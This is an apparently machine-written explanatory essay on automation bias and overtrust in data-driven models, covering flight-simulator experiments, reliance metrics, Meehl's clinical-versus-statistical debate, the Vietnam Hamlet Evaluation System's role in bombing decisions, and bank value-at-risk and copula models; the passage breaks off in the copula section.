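# Overtrust in data-driven models: automation bias and the limits of quantification

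## What overtrust is and why people trust models

Overtrust is relying on a machine, model or adviser more than its reliability for the task justifies. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which at first dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. The same concern now applies to doctors who read a diagnosis off a screen, welfare officers who open a file because of a fraud score, and bank directors who approve a loss estimate that none of them could have calculated.

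In most of these settings people rely on a data-driven model, a procedure that turns recorded data into a score, a forecast or a recommendation. The model can be anything from a formula with two terms to a neural network with billions of parameters. Software that only advises, while a person formally makes the decision, is called a decision support system. Organisations usually count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or stop it, and it helps only if the person notices when the system is wrong.

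Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The report adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a writer accepts a spell checker's wrong correction. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling because it isn't underlined.

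People can also rely on a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that check software for security holes, summarises the older terms: misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, which false alarms often cause. It also extends these terms beyond humans by examining whether a language model defers too much to the scanning tool it uses. Between misuse and disuse lies calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the model is on the case at hand. The term is borrowed from forecasting, where a probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast. Calibrated trust requires more than knowing a model's average reliability, because someone who always follows a model that is right 90% of the time will also follow it in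 the 10% of cases where it is wrong.

### An experiment with a fallible co-pilot

The standard demonstration is a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, described what is evidently the same experiment at greater length in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Most of the detail below comes from that report.

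Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and to respond when any of four gauges went into a red zone. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges. The aid was right on 88 of the session's 100 events. It gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map plainly contradicted. The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate.

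On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gave these percentages in its account of the published paper. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none. The second result has no control group because students without the aid received no instructions from it, but the aided students knew that the gauges in front of them were infallible.

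In Skitka's 1999 study, people with the automated aid averaged 88.7 correct responses over 100 events, and people without it averaged 83.7. The paper's abstract states that the unaided group did better, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Compared with the unaided group, the aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it did not. The aid was therefore worth having, but the people supervising it added almost nothing as a check, since the aid alone was right on 88 events and the screen showed them what they needed to get all 100 right.

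The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced events with 94% reliability, but they estimated about 81%. Its instructions were also 94% accurate, but they estimated about 82%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and many more commission errors (0.66). Students who estimated that the aid had given more false instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. The report's text describes this last correlation in the opposite direction, which does not match the labels in its table. The analysis included only 39 people, so none of these figures deserves much weight on its own.

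Aviation Today also described trials with professional pilots rather than undergraduates. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of the message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

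### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered the most influential explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review in the journal *Human Factors*. Earlier researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means that people detect malfunctions less well when a machine does the task than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two problems overlap heavily and that both result from how people allocate attention.

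Their account, in outline, is that a person with several tasks cannot watch all of them. When one task is automated and the automation has worked well so far, the person watches it less and attends to the others. The system is reliable most of the time, so nothing bad happens, and the person watches it even less. They call this loop "learned carelessness." A visible failure interrupts it by sharply reducing trust, which then slowly recovers. If a failure comes during the careless phase, the person may never consult the raw information, or may look at it without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. The second possibility is harder for designers of safeguards to deal with, because a log of which screens the operator opened would show that the operator had checked.

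The studies in the review support two predictions of this view. Complacency occurs mainly when other work competes for people's attention, and it decreases when the automation's reliability visibly fluctuates. On this view, a system that almost never fails is the hardest to supervise. Experts also become complacent, and practice alone does not eliminate the problem.

One detail of the flight experiment fits the attention account poorly. If the aided students had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the circle better, but they did not. They also did not find the task easier or report less effort. Some of the freed attention apparently went unused. The explanations Skitka gave Aviation Today fit this better. She said that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They also work less hard when they share a task, just as they clap less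 loudly in a crowd than alone, and this can happen when the other team member is a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows better. These explanations do not rule out a shift of attention, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in 1983, before anyone ran these experiments. Her article on industrial process control, *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator must then watch for rare events, which people do badly, and step in at the hardest moments using skills they have had little chance to practice.

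### Measuring reliance

How much people say they trust a system is a weak guide to how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to follow its advice more, as expected. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But the correlation was 0.425, so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to directly measure reliance, which is a behaviour, rather than the attitude of trust.

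The usual method has two steps. The person answers first, then sees the model's advice, and then gives a final answer. This makes it possible to pick out the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Suppose that over 100 yes-or-no cases a model is right in 80 and a person working alone is right in 70, in the following pattern:

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
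| Person starts out right (70) | 58, and keeps all 58 | 12, and keeps 6 |
| Person starts out wrong (30) | 22, and switches to the right answer in 11 | 8, and stays wrong in all 8 |
| Right in the end (75) | 69 | 6 |

The final score of 75 is five points higher than the person's score alone, but lower than the model's. The table also shows twelve cases in which the person had the right answer and received wrong advice. In six of them, the person gave up the right answer and followed the advice. A report that gave only the final score might call the system a success and would leave out these six errors.

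Max Schemmer and colleagues turned the two informative cells into ratios in 2023, and ten of the 22 studies in the review use this approach. Relative AI reliance is the share of the person's own errors that good advice corrected, here 11 of 22, or one half. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that survived bad advice, here 6 of 12, also one half. An older measure counts every wrong final answer that goes with wrong advice as over-reliance, which here gives 14 out of 20. This figure is higher because it includes eight cases in which the person was wrong before seeing any advice, along with the six in which bad advice changed a right answer to a wrong one.

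The ratios also determine whether a human reviewer improves on the model alone. If r is relative AI reliance, s is relative self-reliance, and the person changes nothing when they and the model already agree, the final score is 58 + 22r + 12s. The model alone scores 80, so the pair does better only if 12s is greater than 22(1 − r), meaning that the person corrects more of the model's errors than they reject of its correct answers. With s at one half, the person would need to accept good advice in 16 of the 22 cases to match the model. A person who judged the advice perfectly would score 92, so calibrated trust could raise the score from 75 to as much as 92.

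Experiments show the same imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice in 70% of trials without an explanation and 75% with one, but overrode wrong advice in only 40% and 38%, respectively. These figures cover all trials, not just those where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, so they are not directly comparable to the two ratios. The ratios also assume that everyone starts with an answer, so they miss another effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became less willing to admit not knowing even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

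This literature has a serious limitation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Crowd workers paid by the task have little reason to check the AI's output. Recent trials with physicians have begun to provide evidence from experts.

### The case for models

People cannot avoid overtrust by simply ignoring models, because on many tasks they do worse without them. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person, such as test scores and life history, to predict whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The clinical method relies on an expert's judgment, while the statistical or mechanical method uses a fixed rule, such as an equation. Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies that compared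 the two, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the expert or better. In one study, college counsellors predicting new students' grades had interviews and extra tests to go on, but did no better than a formula that used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude score.

The finding has held up. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with analysing the logic of clinical inference even-handedly. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies to draw on, and they concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method was almost invariably equal or superior. The full meta-analysis, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000,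 put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. Mechanical prediction was clearly better in a third to a half of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In a large share of the studies, the two methods roughly tied. A stricter summary, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the share of studies favouring clinicians at no more than 5%.

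People are good at gathering information but poor at combining it, which is why simple rules do so well by comparison. People weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next, and they seldom learn how their predictions turned out. An equation always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and its weights come from recorded outcomes.

Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from long experience, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because anyone can confirm the broken leg with near certainty, it clearly affects the outcome, and the formula doesn't account for it. Meehl told the story mostly to warn clinicians, who believe they see such exceptions everywhere but, in his view, rarely have evidence that good.

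The broken-leg example shows much of why models are hard to govern. Qualitative knowledge is what people learn from interviews, observation, case files or local experience and do not express as a score. Some of it consists of facts like the broken leg, which justify overriding a model, and some consists of hunches. An institution that discards all of it to get rid of the hunches loses those facts too. Meehl's studies cannot establish how common such facts are in a new setting, because they compared rules with experts on tasks where researchers could check the outcomes, and mostly on people similar to those whose records were used to build the rules. Validation checks whether that similarity still holds by testing a model, before and during use, on data and conditions it was not built on. If a rule predicts grades well in Minnesota, there is some reason to trust it for next year's students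 there, but it has to be checked for students elsewhere.

Besides being compared with experts, a model can be compared with a baseline, a simple method that a complex model must beat to be worth using. Examples are predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, or that nobody in a group will commit a rare offence. A model's skill is how much better it predicts than the baseline. If it stays dry on 90 days out of 100, someone who forecasts "dry" every morning is right 90% of the time, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A model that is right on 92 days makes eight errors instead of ten, a reduction of one fifth. Its 92% accuracy sounds far more impressive than its skill, and people who see only the accuracy can't tell how much to trust the model.

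### Aversion and appreciation

Although formulas regularly beat experts, people sometimes show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a model's advice when following it would give better results. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports five experiments on this. In most of them, participants used the application data of business school students to predict how well each student would do. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Participants who had first watched the model at work chose it less often than those who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes and forgave its errors less readily than a human's. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform the human.

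Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), with results that point the other way. Their participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph or forecast a song's position in the charts, then received advice and could revise the guess. Some participants learned that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, though the number was the same. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first guess divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. If a person first guesses 60 kilos, hears 80 and settles on 70, the weight of advice is 0.5. Participants moved further when they thought an algorithm had produced the number.

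The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The people in the second set of experiments had not seen the algorithm err. They mostly compared it with the judgment of strangers, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Professionals with forecasting experience discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. So a person's trust depends much more on whether they have seen a failure and who the alternative is than on the error rate, which it ought to track.

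This suggests, though neither paper tested it, that institutions are more likely to show appreciation than aversion when a model's errors are slow to appear or nobody counts them. In those cases, people don't have the experience that produces aversion. A person who picks a restaurant from an app's recommendation finds out the same evening whether it was bad. But a welfare office that investigates the people with the highest scores may never learn which of them it should have left alone, and a bank may wait ten years for the kind of loss its model was supposed to anticipate.

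### Why institutions want numbers

Individual psychology explains only part of why people trust models. Governments and companies adopted quantification, the representation of people, places or institutions by numbers that can be compared and combined, long before software could automate it. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials came to prefer it because numbers that follow from public rules are useful to people whose judgment others do not trust, a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Instead of having to defend their own discretion, officials can point to a calculation, which looks impersonal and would have come out the same for anybody.

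Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Its cost-benefit analysis grew more elaborate and more uniform in the mid-twentieth century, as railways, electric utilities and rival federal agencies attacked its projects. The state engineers of nineteenth-century France also calculated extensively, but they belonged to a secure elite and could rely more on their own judgment. On Porter's reading, weak or embattled institutions adopt strict quantification to defend themselves against outside pressure.

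A rule that anyone can check restrains favouritism, and citizens have good reason to want some protection from an official's whims. But it also gives the official a motive to follow the number when it is wrong. An official who wrongly overrides a score has made a personal error, but can defend following a wrong score as following procedure. An organisation can even make off-loading responsibility onto a score part of the job description, as the students did mentally with a monitoring aid.

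In a 1971 speech on marketing to sales executives in New York, the American public opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described how reliance on measurement can go wrong. He named the error the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War. It has four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what they can't easily measure or give it an arbitrary number, which is misleading. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure is not very important, which Yankelovich called blindness. Fourth, they maintain that it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

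The scheme is useful because it places the mistake at the third step, where a gap in the data becomes a belief about the world. The first step is ordinary good practice, and Meehl's equations depend on it. The second is a practical compromise, and an honest analyst can label it as one. Nobody has to decide to take the third step. Staff change, the reports keep the same columns, and after a few years the people reading them have never heard of the things that had no column.

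### Can everything important be measured?

People disagree about whether numbers must leave something out. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought they must, and argued in the 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", that economists had done harm by imitating the physical sciences. Physicists, Hayek argued, can usually observe and measure the factors that matter, but a market depends on the circumstances and plans of millions of people, and no observer can collect them all. Economists therefore have data on only some causes, and are tempted to treat those as the only ones. Hayek's example was unemployment. Total spending and total employment are both measurable and move together, so economists accepted a theory that links them. Hayek thought instead that unemployment arises because wages and prices are out of line across particular trades. Nobody could supply figures for the right wages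 and prices, and Hayek complained that economists had therefore set aside an explanation Hayek considered better.

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, takes the opposite position in *How to Measure Anything* (2007). Much of the disagreement is about what "measure" means. Hubbard counts any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity as a measurement, even if it is inexact. He argues that anything that matters has detectable effects, that people who can detect something can detect more or less of it, and that they can therefore measure it. One of his illustrations is the rule of five. If you ask five randomly chosen employees of a large company how long they travel to work, there is a one in 32 chance that all five answers are above the company's median, and the same chance that all five are below it. The median therefore has a 93.75% chance of lying between the shortest and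 longest answers.

Hubbard has a stronger argument than anyone who declares a thing unmeasurable and stops there. Hubbard also observes that organisations tend to spend their measuring effort on the quantities that matter least to the decision, a complaint Yankelovich could have made. But the rule of five needs a random sample, truthful answers and agreement on what counts as travel to work. Those conditions fail where people have reasons to hide what they think, or where the measurers do not yet know which question to ask. Somebody then has to investigate by other means before anyone can measure anything.

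A narrower version of Hayek's complaint also holds. An official whose model omits a factor today gets no help from the fact that someone could in principle measure it. The official needs to know which facts went into the current model, how well it has done on similar cases, and who might know something it leaves out.

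## Scoring villages in the Vietnam War

From 1967, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade the security and development of rural settlements in South Vietnam. It was fighting alongside the South Vietnamese government against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency. Many of the insurgents were part-time guerrillas who lived in their own villages, so officials could not track the war by the movement of a front line. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study of killings of civilians, calls the system the centrepiece of the Defense Department's attempt to run a war with quantitative analysis.

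That attempt began with Robert McNamara, after whom Yankelovich named the habit of ignoring what is hard to measure. McNamara had applied mathematical planning methods at the Ford Motor Company, and as defense secretary from 1961 to 1968 he recruited young analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how field reports went into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington, where officials used them to allocate resources. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) links two of these reporting systems to the two main US policies. Estimates of enemy strength tracked attrition, the policy of killing insurgents faster than they could recruit, while the hamlet grades tracked pacification, the effort to bring the rural population under the government's control.

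### Grading by hand

The system began in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Each month, the American adviser in each district, usually a military officer, graded every hamlet from A (best) to E on 18 indicators. These included guerrilla activity, the hamlet's defences, schools, medical care and public works. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a separate category. Staff in Saigon compiled the results by computer.

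An army evaluation unit soon hired outside researchers to check the grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon also interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials of 106 hamlets. The advisers relied mostly on their own observations and on the Vietnamese district chief, and fewer than half of them knew any Vietnamese. Advisers in dangerous districts tended to visit fewer of their hamlets. Of the 11 who considered their district insecure, seven saw fewer than 60% of their hamlets in a month, compared with three of the 14 who considered theirs safe.

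Advisers also knew things that the form had no place for. They could not record whether people were loyal to the government, which was the point of pacification. The education indicator counted government schools but not the country's strong private ones. Several advisers thought that private trade had improved life in their district more than any government programme, but they had nowhere to enter it. A large hamlet got one set of grades even if it was safe at one end and dangerous at the other. Some complaints came from careless reading, such as the objection from the Mekong Delta that the form covered roads and not canals, which were in the small print. The form included a question about how confident advisers were, but only 13 of the 40 considered it essential.

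Pool and colleagues tested the grades by comparing them with ratings based on the interviews. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The advisers' security grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the hamlet chiefs' accounts and the researchers' own ratings. Their development grades had a correlation of 0.30 with the chiefs' accounts and 0.14 with the researchers' ratings. The correlation between the overall grades and ordinary villagers' accounts was only 0.07. Advisers and villagers were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%.

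These figures probably understate how accurate the grades were. The interviewers could not enter the most dangerous hamlets, so nearly all the hamlets in the comparison had a B, C or D, and correlations shrink when the cases are similar. Villagers may also have been guarded with strangers. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for following trends in the country and its districts, but not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. An average can be more reliable than the individual grades behind it because many of their errors cancel out.

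The advisers had some reason to report progress, since their superiors could take rising scores as a sign of good work. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, claimed in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed the forms or left them to subordinates, and raised the scores over time to feign success. Pool and colleagues found no such inflation over advisers' tours, although advisers were more optimistic than other observers about development. The researchers warned, however, that advisers might feel called on to show progress if commanders emphasized the report more. The army's count of enemy dead created a much worse incentive. In 1970, army lawyers saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the count encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians.

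### How the revised system calculated a grade

After two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions, the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and others quarterly, and a computer calculated the grades from their answers. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the procedure.

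The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, or submodels. Within each one, the computer applied Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It began by giving a hamlet an equal chance of belonging to each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). For every answer, it then multiplied the probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet of that class would give that answer, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The following example uses invented probabilities and only two answers, that nobody attacked the hamlet and that the village has no guerrilla unit:

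| Class | Points | At the start | Chance of "no attack" in this class | After the first answer | Chance of "no guerrilla unit" in this class | After both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 90% | 45% | 80% | 65.5% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 27.3% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 5.5% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.5% |

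The submodel's score is the average of the points, weighted by the final probabilities. Here it is about 4.56, which the computer rounded to 5. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time, in several layers, until one was left. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. If this hamlet scores 4.50 on another submodel, that score also rounds to 5, and the pair gives a 5, or an A. If the other score is 4.49, it rounds to 4, the average of 4.5 rounds down to 4, and the hamlet gets a B.

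Repeated rounding down could lower a hamlet's score by a whole grade. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 average 4. But if the computer averages the 5 with a 4 and the other 4 with the 3, rounding down each time, it gets 4 and 3, which it then averages and rounds down to 3.

The probabilities came from military officers and were less scientific than the formula makes them look. For one submodel, officers received a survey that read, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor." Their estimates varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Such choices could change a grade. In the example, if the officers had put the chance of "no guerrilla unit" in a C hamlet at 40% instead of 20%, the score would have been 4.48 and the hamlet would have received a 4.

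Military planners saw only each hamlet's final grade. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so nobody could tell a hamlet that had narrowly missed an A from one in the middle of the B range. The grade also merged two different things, security and development. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that these two factors accounted for about 95% of the variation the system's items had in common.

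### From progress report to bombing target

Many people close to the system distrusted it at first. Pool and colleagues found that only one of the four regional military headquarters made much use of the grades for management. The others mainly put them in briefings, and some staff told the interviewers that they could not learn what they needed from machine records. Higher up, officials used the grades to compile national statistics. By 1970 the US government believed that 93% of the rural population lived in relatively secure villages. The historian Gregory Daddis has argued that the main failing was at this level, where officials relied on summary figures without working out what they implied about whether policies were effective.

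Beginning in 1970, two years after McNamara left office, a low score under the revised grades also made a hamlet more likely to be bombed. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and regional commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a flight, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew so that they could assign more flights. Planners considered the hamlet's grade along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the goals for the region.

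### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show the effect of the bombing, because commanders bombed places where the insurgency was already strong. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets whose scores fell just on either side of a rounding threshold, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Hamlets at 4.49 and 4.50 were practically the same, but they could receive different grades and therefore different amounts of bombing. The economists found the officers' probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the advisers' answers on old computer tapes, and used them to recalculate the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed.

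In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for similar hamlets just above it. The average share was 28%. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in bombing gives an estimate of the effect of bombing. The table shows the estimated change when a hamlet goes from no strikes to the average level, over the period until the US withdrawal.

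| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
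| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their growth suggests that bombing produced new insurgents and did not merely move existing ones around. Bombing had weaker effects on the economy and no clear effect on health care. It also did not measurably reduce the hamlets' populations, although some American strategists had hoped it would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them.

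Several checks suggest that the bombing caused these differences. Before the grading, hamlets on either side of a threshold had similar levels of bombing, Viet Cong attacks and public services. Advisers could not have deliberately moved a hamlet across a threshold, because they did not know the probabilities and never saw the unrounded scores. Ground troops, naval forces and development teams did not go more often to hamlets just below a threshold, which leaves bombing as the likely cause. The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the new system was still a pilot and the computer calculated grades without sending them to planners. Hamlets just below a threshold that year received no extra bombing.

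The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. For guerrilla squads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points, and the estimates for attacks and civic groups fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The results apply only to places where the grade affected the decision to bomb, since planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade. Most of the outcome data come from the advisers' forms, but military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction.

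Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near the boundary between a region under the US Marines and one under the Army. The Marines put small units in villages, worked with local forces and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied on heavy firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marine region had better education and health care, fewer attacks and a smaller armed Viet Cong presence, though the Viet Cong's political organisation was just as active. People in the wider Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one across rounding lines, because the two services may have differed in other ways.

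### Bad measurement, wrong use or wrong theory

The grades measured some things poorly, particularly development and single hamlets, but they contained real information. Dell and Querubin, who used the system's data for most of their results, say that large changes in the grades tracked changes in security. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger 2022) describes the system as highly controversial even at the time. Robert Komer, who directed the pacification agency, thought in 1970 that it might be left to academics to make full use of the system, and some have since found it valuable. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the data to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled, a pattern that existing theories predicted and pure noise would not have produced.

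Using the grade to choose bombing targets was a different kind of mistake. The grade summarised general conditions in a hamlet, including its economy and public services, but did not show where the guerrillas were or whether an aircraft could hit them without killing their neighbours. Half of the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. An accurate grade could help an official decide which district needed more attention, but choosing a target requires different information, and this is still true of AI-supported targeting in 2026. Pool and colleagues had advised against using the first version of the system to plan for individual hamlets, but they also suggested that advisers could use it to choose priority areas for military operations.

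The most serious fault was the theory of the war. General William Westmoreland, the US commander until 1968, expected firepower to reduce the enemy's forces and destroy their morale. If he was right, hamlets that got extra bombing because of a rounding rule should have become safer, but the insurgency there grew. More accurate grades would have changed which hamlets were bombed, but would not have made bombing work. There were also warnings outside the grades. Between 1964 and 1968, RAND interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners and found that volunteers reported grievances against the government more often than men the Viet Cong had forced to join.

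Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, looked for a better formula by keeping the submodels and changing the tables that combine them. They aimed to improve military, economic and social outcomes while limiting the risk of making some places worse off. Their formula rates most places as more secure and gives military factors less weight, so they call the original too pessimistic. But commanders bombed places with low grades, so a formula that raises the grades may improve outcomes simply by reducing the bombing. Jia and colleagues treat late 1969 as the first quarter in which commanders used the grades, but Dell and Querubin place that quarter in the pilot, when planners did not receive them. If Dell and Querubin are right, the grades could not have affected outcomes through bombing in that quarter.

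The military could have discovered the harm at the time, because its computers held records of both the strikes and what happened afterwards in the same hamlets. But a routine accuracy check would have missed it. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more bombing. An analyst who checked whether hamlets with low grades stayed dangerous would have found that they did, and might have trusted the system more. To detect the harm, officials needed to compare similar hamlets that received different amounts of bombing. They could have done this by giving planners the grades for only some districts at first and checking whether security improved there.

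## Bank risk models and the supervisors who test them

Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose. Since the late 1990s, supervisors in many countries have required banks to compare some of those estimates with their actual results, a check that the users of the hamlet grades never had. But the check covered only losses that appear within a day. The largest losses of the 2007–2008 financial crisis came from securities that looked safe until house prices fell across the United States.

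### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. Banks often calculate VaR from past prices. The bank takes the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, works out what each day's changes would do to its present holdings, and sorts the 500 results from worst to best. The five worst results make up 1%, so the VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss.

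VaR lets a director compare a bond desk with a currency desk, but it does not show how large the losses on the worst days would be. Two desks can both have a VaR of $10 million even if one would lose $11 million on its worst day in 100 and the other would lose $500 million. A bank that limits its traders by VaR alone gives them a reason to choose positions like the second desk's if those earn a little more on the other 99 days.

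### Pricing a pool of loans

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of securities backed by a pool of debts, such as corporate bonds. The issuer divides the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, the mezzanine tranches take the next, and the senior tranche loses money only after the others are used up. The senior tranche's risk therefore depends heavily on how likely the borrowers are to default together.

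To estimate this, banks and rating agencies used a family of models called the Gaussian copula. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reconstructs the history of these models from documents and interviews. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Actuaries used copulas for annuities that cover a married couple, because one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. David X. Li, a bank modeller who had studied actuarial science, applied the same mathematics to the time until companies default. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, had already built a simpler version between 1987 and 1991. He had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, and used the most familiar option, the bell-shaped normal or Gaussian distribution.

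In Vasicek's simplest case, all the loans are alike. The modeller gives each borrower a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation, ρ, sets how much of the score the borrowers share. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which is −2.05 if each loan has a 2% chance of default. In a large pool, individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on M. If ρ is 0.3, about 0.7% of the loans default in an average economy (M = 0), 3.6% default when M is −1, and 20% default when M is −2.46. An economy at least that bad should come up about once in 145 draws.

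Now take a senior tranche that loses money once more than 20% of the pool has defaulted, and assume that lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan. The formula gives these chances that the tranche will take a loss:

| Correlation between borrowers | If each loan has a 2% chance of default | If each loan has a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 14.6% |
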